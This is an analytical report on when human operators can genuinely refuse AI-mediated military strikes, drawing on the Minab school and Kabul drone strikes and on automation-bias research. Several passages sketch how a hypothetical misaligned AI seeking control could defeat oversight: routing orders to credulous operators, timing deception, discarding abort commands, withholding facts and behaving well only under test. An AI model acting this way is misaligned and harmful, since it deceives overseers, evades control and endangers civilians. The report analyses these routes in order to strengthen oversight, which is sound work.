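# When a human operator can genuinely refuse a machine-mediated strike

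## What it means to be able to refuse

A machine-mediated strike is an attack in which software supplies the target, relays the order, guides the weapon, or does several of these. Armed forces that use such software usually keep a person in the process, and they point to that person when critics ask what happens if the software is wrong. This person is the operator, whose action or inaction can still decide whether a particular strike goes ahead. The operator may be a remote pilot, an officer approving a list of targets, or a crew member who watches an automatic system and can override it.

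Whether the operator could refuse and have the strike stop is a separate question. It depends on accurate information, time to decide, and both the authority and a working means to abort (to stop or divert an attack after somebody has ordered or launched it). It also depends on how independent the operator's screens and controls are of the system being overseen, and on how much operators differ from one another. These last two factors matter most in the hardest case, when an AI system is itself trying to bring the strike about.

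### From a database entry to a school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its findings. Officials plan to withhold the report until after the US midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The sequence of events below therefore relies largely on accounts from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN, and parts of it may be wrong.

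The Minab school strike began with an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reconstruction, reports that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but entered the observation in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Correcting the record then could have taken the site off the list years before anyone planned to hit it.

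The record then went into Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar and signals intelligence; it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. Planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Anyone preparing the target could have sent it back for checking, and the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

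Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), lawyers and commanders reviewed the proposal next, and any of them could have objected. Confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Some staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, which looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

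Senior commanders gave the approval. Zachary Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that for "expediency" they bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date.

Every strike has a last abort point, the latest moment at which a human action can still prevent it. At Minab, a crew launched Tomahawk cruise missiles. A crew can refuse to fire, but if it has only a set of coordinates, it has almost no basis for refusing. Once the missiles were in flight, stopping the strike would have required a working link to them and someone with a reason to use it. The people best placed to learn that the site was a school seem to have been analysts and reviewers working long before the last abort point.

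### The counterfactual test

Most of the people in that chain had some kind of veto on paper. A veto is genuine only if, had there been good reason to refuse, the operator would have known it, could have acted in time, and would have stopped the strike by refusing.

A "good reason" here is a fact about the target, such as the building being full of children, whether or not the operator's screen shows it. If the term meant a reason in the evidence the operator sees, a perfectly deceived operator would pass the test trivially, because they would never have a reason to refuse and so could never fail to act on one. The reviewers at Minab had an overwhelming reason to refuse but, on Bloomberg's account, did not know it.

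For an operator who is willing to refuse, the test is a product of probabilities. Let *R* be the presence of good reason, *K* the operator's knowing it, *A* the operator's acting before the last abort point, and *S* the strike's stopping as a result. Then

P(refusal works | *R*) = P(*K* | *R*) × P(*A* | *K*, *R*) × P(*S* | *A*, *K*, *R*).

If each of the three factors is 0.9, their product is about 0.73, so even a fairly good arrangement fails to prevent roughly a quarter of the strikes that somebody should have stopped. If the first factor is close to zero, as it seems to have been for the Minab reviewers, more time or authority can't make up for it.

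The last factor, whether a refusal stops the strike, also needs a strict reading. If a commander can immediately give the same order to another crew, one crew's refusal does not stop the strike. The rate at which operators refuse is poor evidence of whether they can stop a strike, since someone who approves every strike for a year may have been able to stop all of them or none.

### Where the person stands

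Discussions of control usually sort systems by the position of the human. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, use "human in the loop" for a person who approves the machine's output and "human on the loop" for one who monitors it and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody is in a position to approve or override. If an operator is distracted, late or cut off, a strike that needs approval does not happen, while one that is only monitored goes ahead. But knowing that a person was in the loop, as the commanders who approved the Minab target were, does not settle the counterfactual test.

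Weapons also differ in how a person controls them. In teleoperation, a person steers the weapon or its platform from a distance and releases or guides each strike, as with the American MQ-9 Reaper drone. On 29 August 2021, as many as six Reapers followed a white Toyota around Kabul for eight hours, according to Geographical Imaginations (2023), before US forces fired a Hellfire missile at it and killed ten civilians. Common Dreams (2021), relaying the New York Times and the Washington Post, reports that an operator quickly scanned the courtyard and saw a single adult man, and that three children approached the car during the 30 seconds or so the missile took to arrive. Evidence of a child was visible two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Sources differ on who made the decision. Coffee or Die names the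 commander of the strike cell, while the defence publication Janes reports that the ground force commander at Kabul's airport approved the launch.

Supervised autonomy means that the system selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. Navies and air-defence units use it where incoming missiles leave no time to approve each shot. The system fires by default, so the person, who is described as "on the loop", has to notice that something is wrong and override it.

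In autonomous terminal engagement, a person chooses the target or area, and the weapon completes the final approach and attack without further human input. The Minab missiles fit this description if they simply flew to the coordinates entered for them. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that this was "almost definitely" the case, though he has no inside knowledge of the strike. In this kind of attack, the person is in the loop at launch and out of it afterwards, so two of the labels can apply to a single flight.

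### Four conditions of oversight, and what an adversary adds

A more general account of what an overseer needs comes from research on civilian AI. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and arrive at four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world.
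- *Epistemic access*: the person has sufficient knowledge of their decision situation, including what the system is doing and which interventions would help.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide for any course of action open to them and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep defeats this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

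On their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and use "effective" to mean effective enough in the context.

Causal power rules out what they call pseudo-options, which only seem to let a person influence the system. Their examples are a malfunctioning stop button and a setting in which the human's actions have no effect by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. The distinction applies fairly well to strikes. An operator who would face a court martial for aborting has a real option, though law and military policy determine how unattractive it is. It is a pseudo-option if the abort command never reaches the missile,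 or if refusing only sends the order to the next console. A button that doesn't work feels the same as one that does until somebody presses it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people bear responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

The four conditions map onto the five used here as follows.

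| Condition for genuine refusal | Nearest condition of effective oversight | Part of the test it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Epistemic access | Would the operator have known? |
| Time to decide | Epistemic access, causal power, self-control | Could they have acted in time? |
| Authority and a working means to abort | Causal power | Would the strike have stopped? |
| Independence from the system | No direct counterpart | All of it, if the system is hostile |
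| Variety among operators | Partly fitting intentions, across a group | All of it, over many operators |

Time has its own row because it affects the others. Sterz and colleagues point out that having only a few seconds to react can leave a person without enough knowledge, and that an override available only for a split second may be equivalent to having none.

Independence and variety fit the scheme badly because the four conditions do not distinguish a machine that errs from one that works against its overseer. If a targeting system merely errs, its mistakes will sometimes coincide by chance with a tired operator or a dropped link, but the average value of the product above is a fair measure of the arrangement's safety. A system that adapts its behaviour to bring the strike about can arrange the coincidence. It can wait for a shift when oversight is weak and show the operator a picture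 with no sign of a problem. If it has reached the abort channel, which is the whole path from the control through the communications link to the weapon, it can discard the abort command and display a confirmation.

In a hypothetical group of ten operators, nine would each stop a wrongful strike with probability 0.9, and the tenth with probability 0.1. If wrongful orders reach the operators at random, the group stops 82% of them. If the machine chooses who receives each order, it can send them all to the tenth operator, and the group stops only 10%. Variety among operators makes it less likely that one false story will deceive them all, but it also lets an adversary that controls the routing pick the most credulous operator.

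The Minab strike is a reason not to overstate the contrast. Several layers of review relied on the same outdated record. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. This lack of independence did damage, though the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the target, let alone schemed to have it hit.

### Why refusal bears on takeover

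Using armed force has so far required the cooperation of many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, bases its argument on this dependence. Even dictators rely on soldiers, and human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. Autonomous weapons that fully replace soldiers would remove that check. A plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. The report describes four routes to a coup: military systems designed to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, hacking, and the rapid secret build-up of a private force.

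Its main subject is people who use loyal AI. It only briefly discusses misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Plotters might stage a coup with such a system without knowing it was misaligned, and succeed until it seized power for itself. This report considers a wider threat, the would-be AI controller, which is an AI system that seeks to direct armed force without legitimate authority, for its own ends or for a small group it serves.

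The argument about personnel applies fully to a misaligned AI, because a weapon that needs no soldiers leaves nobody to refuse an order, whoever gives it. The argument about hacking also applies, since an AI system with strong cyber skills can break in without a human sponsor. Detection is a problem in both cases, because a system that conceals its goals might pass the same tests as one that conceals whom it serves. Much of the politics is different. A head of state can cite formal authority when demanding that military systems obey him, but a misaligned AI must forge that authority, steal it or work through someone who has it. An operator who can check an order with its supposed author therefore has a better chance of catching the fraud. One of the report's remedies, sharing AI capabilities among several institutions, helps to keep ambitious people in check but helps much less if every institution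 runs a copy of the same misaligned model.

Forethought's scenarios assume AI far more capable than what existed when the report appeared in April 2025, and its military ones mostly assume wide deployment without human soldiers. Operators matter before that stage, in forces that are only partly automated. An operator who can genuinely refuse is someone whose compliance the force still needs, whereas one whose refusal has no effect only adds to the headcount. But if a few battalions can be enough for a coup, it seems that a few units whose operators cannot refuse might be enough too, however sound the arrangements elsewhere, so an average across the whole force would be misleading. At Minab, one wrong entry passed every review without anyone steering it, which suggests that a would-be AI controller might have to do very little.

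### Ability and willingness

An operator may be able to refuse a strike but choose not to. Sterz and colleagues count this as a failure of oversight, under the heading of fitting intentions, which is right for their purposes. This discussion concerns only the ability to refuse. Experiments on obedience try to measure how readily people defy orders they are able to defy.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the people who reviewed the Minab target lacked the ability to refuse, because they saw no sign that anything was wrong. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had the warnings and went ahead anyway. Both accounts may be true, since they describe different people. The two failures are not fully distinct, because a commander with more than 1,000 targets and a few days may have had no realistic way to follow up every alert, and a warning that nobody has time to read is little better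 than none. Still, they need different remedies. Correcting the database entry would have given the reviewers a reason to object, but the commanders, by CNN's account, already had one.

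## Accurate information

An operator can act on a good reason to refuse only if the relevant facts reach them before the last abort point.

### What the operator has to know

For most strikes, the operator needs to know five things. The first two are what the target is and who else is there. The third is who gave the order and on what authority, because an order from an impostor is a reason to refuse even when the target is an enemy tank. The fourth is what the weapon is about to do, including where it will hit and how far the blast will reach. The fifth is roughly what an abort would cause, since a missile turned away from one building has to come down somewhere else, and friendly troops may be depending on the strike.

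An operator can check some of these facts and has to take others on trust.

| Fact | How it usually arrives | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| What the target is | A label in a database, or software's classification of an image | The image itself, if it is recent and the operator has access to it |
| Who else is there | An estimate of civilian presence | Live video, for the area and minutes it covers |
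| Who gave the order, and on what authority | A message on the command network | The order's author, if the operator can reach them another way |
| What the weapon is about to do | Coordinates and an aim point on a display | Whether the display matches the order |
| What an abort would cause | An estimate, or nothing at all | Very little in advance |

Much of the middle column consists of conclusions. A person can see a wall or a playground in a picture, but "Revolutionary Guard facility" is an inference that somebody drew, perhaps years ago, and the label doesn't include the evidence for it.

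Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza, show how little of a machine's conclusion a human may check. Carnegie Endowment (2026) relays reports that analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. The analysts could verify the target's sex, but the claim that he was a combatant came from the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early accounts of seconds-long reviews are probably incorrect and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

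A true belief with good grounds can still fall short of knowledge. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank who aims at a building while watching a usually reliable surveillance feed. An enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false picture of civilians walking past. By coincidence, civilians really are walking past. The soldier's belief is true, and the feed's good record justifies it, but she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Devitt borrows a remedy from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who required that a belief "track" the facts, meaning that it would have been different if the facts had been different.

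Under the counterfactual test, an operator knows something only if their belief tracks the facts. The reviewers' belief that the Minab site was a Guard facility did not, because they would have held it whether or not a school had opened there.

Human sources can fail in the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Agreement among sources is weaker evidence than it seems if one of them has told the others what to expect, which is a problem of independence.

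### Why most refusals are mistaken

Even good information leaves some doubt, so an operator also needs to decide how much doubt is enough to refuse a strike. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates sensitivity from threshold, both of which affect how often a person refuses. Sensitivity is how well the available evidence lets the operator tell wrongful strikes from rightful ones. The threshold is how suspicious the operator has to be before refusing.

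In the standard model, every proposed strike raises some level of suspicion in the operator, who refuses when it exceeds a threshold. The levels for rightful strikes form a bell curve, and the levels for wrongful strikes form a second bell curve with a higher peak position on the suspicion scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written *d*′. Better information moves the curves apart, which reduces both refusals of rightful strikes and approvals of wrongful ones. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

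Suppose that one of 1,000 proposed strikes is wrongful. According to Military Times, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, so this could be a day's work. The operator catches 90% of wrongful strikes and wrongly doubts 5% of the rest. The expected number of refusals is

0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 999 ≈ 51,

and the share of refusals that are right is 0.9/51, or about 2%. This is a capable operator, with a *d*′ of about 2.9. The refusals are mostly mistaken because rightful strikes are so much more common that a small error rate among them swamps the one case that matters.

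If you did this job and refused about fifty strikes, somebody would recheck the target each time and almost always find nothing wrong. Colleagues who told you that your doubts were nearly always misplaced would be correct. But you might never hear about the wrongful strikes you approved, particularly if nobody visited the site afterwards, so all the feedback you got would encourage you to doubt less.

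An operator who responds by refusing less often, and wrongly doubts only 0.1% of rightful strikes, will refuse about 1.4 strikes in 1,000 and be right in 30% of those refusals. If the information is no better than before, the operator now catches only 43% of wrongful strikes instead of 90%, even though the higher share of correct refusals looks like better judgement.

The original fifty refusals were better than approving everything only if a wrongful strike is more than about 55 times as bad as a needless refusal. That is easy to accept if refusing means an hour's delay while somebody looks at a new photograph, but the operator's superiors may well disagree if it means losing an enemy commander for good.

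All of this assumes that wrongful strikes occur at random. A would-be AI controller can instead wait until the operator has stopped doubting, which in this example cuts the chance of being caught by about half. It can speed this up by proposing rightful strikes with something odd about them, so that the operator objects and then learns that the machine was right. It can also pick a wrongful strike that looks ordinary. If the strike looks exactly like a rightful one, *d*′ is zero and the operator refuses it no more often than any other, which is 5% of the time at the beginning and 0.1% once the habit has formed.

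### What people do with a machine's advice

In many machine-mediated strikes, the operator's evidence includes the machine's assessment, which can lead to automation bias. This bias causes errors of commission, when a person follows a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Researchers have mostly run experiments on errors of commission.

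Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants a simulated drone mission and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight grey images in sequence, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, decided again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, and over 12 trials it agreed or disagreed at random, half the time each.

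The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first and 67.3% in the second. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second, where the final figure was worse than chance. A robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and even a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box changed people's minds in 65.1% of disagreements. People who first thought they had seen civilians gave way less often than those who thought they had seen enemies. This is mildly encouraging, because changing an identification from civilian to enemy can get civilians killed.

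Holbrook and colleagues seem a little harsh in concluding that their participants were dramatically disposed to overtrust unreliable AI. A robot that was right 72% of the time, and whose errors were independent of the participant's, would have disagreed in about 40% of trials, or roughly five out of twelve, while the random robot disagreed in six. Nobody told the participants which answers were correct, so they had almost no way to tell a useful adviser from a useless one. But an operator who never learns which approved strikes were wrongful is in much the same position. The researchers also acknowledge that their task didn't resemble military targeting and that they didn't recruit people with military expertise.

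Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each participant judged whether ten partly obscured aircraft were friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was correct.

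The predicted probability that a person would switch answers on an AI system's advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If they are right, a short familiarisation course might make operators more credulous. However, switching is not an error when the advice is correct, so these figures include both good and bad decisions to switch. The estimate for people with the most background also rests on relatively few respondents, since three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the AI background scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

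Neither experiment tested people in military service. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets there. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could confirm the right answer by eye. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the analysis counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

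These rates are far below those Holbrook and colleagues found, partly because Holbrook and colleagues calculated theirs only from disagreements. The evidence people had in front of them probably matters too. The people judging aircraft could compare a picture with a guide, while those on the simulated drone mission had only a fading memory of a symbol. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, those who gave way had an average initial confidence of 49%, against 66% for those who held firm. People seem to defer most when they have the least to check against, which is a reason to give operators raw evidence as well as warnings about bias.

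Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of military education and exposure to AI, but concede that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. They still did better after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart and one of them covered nine countries. The cadets were also students who used this adviser ten times at most. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more errors of automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Somebody who has seen a targeting system be right for months may therefore be more prone to automation bias than the cadets were. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, carries a prediction,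 based on argument rather than experiment, that people who have to keep up with such systems will bundle decisions together and defer excessively.

The cadets were also more responsive to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. This is sensible, but any description of a system's testing is already an interpretation, and whoever writes it can influence how far operators defer.

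Distrusting the machine can also be dangerous. Both cadets and members of the public failed to adopt correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, though this measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

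People also distrust machines more on some subjects than on others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned the robot's moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel" but distrusted its advice. Participants may not have acted as they reported, but even if they did, scepticism about a machine's moral authority gives little protection when the machine misidentifies a building.

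Errors of omission remain the larger gap in this evidence. In all these experiments the adviser either gave an opinion or was absent, so no participant could be falsely reassured by a running system that raised no alarm. By the officials' account, this happened at Minab, where staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence.

### The target information at Minab

The physical facts about the school are the best established, because outsiders can check them against satellite images. Amnesty International's analysis, reported by Military Times, dates the wall between the school and the Guard compound to between 2013 and 2016. The building stood fewer than 100 yards from a long-standing naval installation. It had separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express, and Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media. A reviewer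 with no special expertise could have looked at a recent photograph and doubted that the building was military.

Much less is certain about how the military handled the information. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the outdated intelligence came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg's later account, carried in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, adds that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. A separate UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. Its finding concerns US responsibility and doesn't establish what the software did.

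The allegations about AI vary in strength. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated hundreds of coordinates in the first day of the campaign. Military Times adds that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications. Both claims are about the campaign as a whole. The allegation most specific to the school is Bloomberg's report, cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, and the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because humans had curated the outdated data.

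Even if Maven did recommend the site, it is unclear whether the software contributed to the error or only passed on a record that people had already misclassified. There is also no public evidence that a language model ranked this target or wrote a justification for striking it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that the company has since built tools to re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The new tools are consistent with Palantir's denial, because software can lack a useful check without malfunctioning.

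On these accounts, the reviewers' problem was sensitivity. Reviewers who had only the old record couldn't tell a school from a real Guard compound, so a more suspicious reviewer could only have refused more targets indiscriminately. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the database warnings did have a signal, but how informative it was depends on how many other targets carried the same warning, which isn't public. If most did, a commander would have found it hard to tell the school's record from hundreds of old records that were still correct.

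Better checking could help both reviewers and commanders. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisages using AI to compare and corroborate data from several platforms, and warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Some targeting experts would also like automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies. Such a check might well have caught the Minab error if it had used a second source that the old record had not contaminated.

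### Whether opacity defeats oversight

Some critics think better information about targets would not address the main problem. Maoz (2026), a cognitive neuroscientist, argued in MIT Technology Review in April that having humans in the loop of an AI war is an illusion, because nobody fully understands how these systems work. This leaves an "intention gap" between what the machine is computing and what an overseer can understand before a strike. He calls for research into what AI systems are trying to do, including mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.

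A reply on the forum LessWrong, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, cites Minab to argue against him. It attributes the failure to stale data rather than any hidden intention. A naval officer can authorise a Tomahawk without understanding its guidance algorithm, as long as she knows what the weapon can do, how it fails and what rules govern its use. Similarly, an officer using a targeting system needs to know its error rates under realistic conditions, which developers can measure by testing each component separately. One proposed component would only flag reference data older than the target's last confirmed status.

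For a single strike, accurate facts about the target can substitute for an explanation of the model. A planning system might recommend bombing an arms depot at four in the afternoon rather than at night because its scoring counts deaths among the day shift as a benefit. The operator sees a legitimate target and a high chance of success, but not why the system recommends the afternoon, which is the gap Maoz describes. An operator who knows that 200 civilians work there by day can still refuse without learning the reason.

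Explanations may even do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They also cite findings that designs work better when they push people to verify outputs independently. If the system generates an explanation about itself, the operator can't check that either.

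The reply goes too far in places. It assumes that a model helped select the school, which remains an allegation. It also suggests that a tool for checking dates would plausibly have prevented the strike, although CNN's sources describe commanders bypassing such warnings. Finally, an error rate is only an average. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. An officer who knows this has good reason to be careful but still doesn't know which identifications are wrong.

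Knowing the weapon is not enough either, since an officer at Minab could have known everything about the Tomahawk and still sent it to a school. The reply's standard resembles one that a UN group of governmental experts recorded in 2018 and that Devitt quotes. Under the UN group's standard, the operator should know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that they suit the environment, and have "sufficient and reliable information" about them.

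In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) agrees with Maoz that the human in the loop offers false comfort, but locates the danger in how people use the machine. Her example of successful delegation is the US Navy's F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable. She argues that testing, doctrine and training can manage over-reliance elsewhere. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but everyone on deck sees whether a launch succeeds, so trust in the computer can track its performance, whereas the people who approve strikes often don't learn what they hit.

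Maoz's worry is more serious for a system with aims of its own. Measured error rates predict future behaviour only if the system behaves in use as it did under test, and an AI seeking control would have a strong reason to do well in testing. It could also propose only genuine military targets, choosing those whose destruction would clear the way for its own forces. Each operator would have accurate facts about the target and would approve the strike for good reasons. The reasons to refuse would be who was choosing the targets and why, and an operator who sees one target at a time would struggle to discover either.

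## Time to decide

An operator cannot act on a good reason to refuse a strike if they learn of it too late. In the 2021 Kabul strike, anyone watching the video had about 30 seconds, the missile's flight time, to notice the children approaching the car, realise that they were in danger and get the missile diverted.

### A time budget

The time an operator needs in order to refuse is a sum of five parts, and the time available is the gap between two moments:

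time needed = noticing + understanding + judging + acting + link delay

time available = last abort point − moment the relevant fact becomes visible

An operator can refuse a strike only if the time available is longer than the time needed. Designers can change most of the factors that determine these times, some much more than others.

| Term | What it covers | What design can change |
|---|---|---|
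| Noticing | From the fact appearing on a screen to the operator attending to it | A great deal, through alerts, fewer screens and shorter shifts |
| Understanding | Working out what the fact means for this strike | Something, through clearer pictures, but human perception sets a floor |
| Judging | Deciding whether the reason is good enough to refuse | Something, through rules agreed beforehand, though hard cases stay slow |
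| Acting | Using the control, or getting permission to use it | A great deal, since a switch is faster than a call to a commander |
| Link delay | The command's journey to the weapon, and the weapon's response | Something, through the choice of link, within limits set by distance and jamming |
| Moment of visibility | When the operator could first see the fact | A great deal, through better sensors and faster reporting |
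| Last abort point | When a human action can no longer prevent the strike | A great deal, if the weapon can turn away late in its flight |

Suppose an operator watching the Kabul car would take 10 seconds to notice the children, 6 to understand, 5 to judge and 3 to act, and the command would take 1 second to reach the missile. These invented figures add up to 25 seconds. If nobody can divert the missile during its last 8 seconds, only 22 are available, so the operator is 3 seconds too slow. An alert that halved the noticing time would cut the total to 20 seconds and make refusal possible. A child was reportedly visible two minutes before the actual strike, which would have given this operator more than enough time, so the missile's flight time can't explain that failure.

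The time an operator needs varies from one occasion to the next, so an operator who needs 20 seconds on average and has 25 will still be too late whenever they are distracted. In the counterfactual test, a shortage of time lowers both the chance that the operator knows of the good reason and the chance that they act on it before the last abort point.

Automation can give people time as well as take it away. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Patricia Brennan, a serving US Air Force officer, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time that threat intelligence took to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to 2 or 3 seconds. If the system were built to send warnings about civilians too, they could reach an operator up to half an hour earlier.

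An AI seeking control could shorten the time available for a decision without lying. If it influences the display and the schedule, it can release a true but inconvenient fact late, bring the launch forward, or raise a real alarm on another screen at the critical moment.

### How long people take to notice and respond

Of the steps that take up an operator's time, noticing a problem is probably the least predictable. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, a task modelled on wartime radar watches. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. The jumps came several times an hour, whereas an operator may go months without seeing a wrongful strike, which makes staying alert even harder.

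Researchers have measured how quickly people take over from automated cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system that allowed ten seconds might give a typical driver enough time but the slowest drivers far too little.

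Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues in a 2026 policy paper that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about 7. One of its two sources is a laboratory study of drivers by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter. Participants watched short clips of traffic and then reconstructed the scene. Their placement of the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Seven seconds therefore looks too short even for traffic, and an operator deciding whether a building is still a barracks has to work out more than the positions of objects.

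Some military decisions allow less time than this. The operator of the American Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in the Iraq war in 2003 had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues, citing work from 2004 and 2012, that automation bias grows as people have less time to decide. The more recent aircraft-identification results, including those of the West Point cadets, come from people in a hurry, so they can't show how much better the same people would have done with a minute.

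### How many weapons one person can supervise

Operators rarely have only one thing to watch. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on the share of a person's time that each robot takes up, so a person can run ten robots if each needs a tenth of their time.

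The formula has two inputs. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person takes to bring it back up. Fan-out (*FO*) is then

*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

If a drone can fly for 270 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it, the fan-out is 270/30 + 1 = 10.

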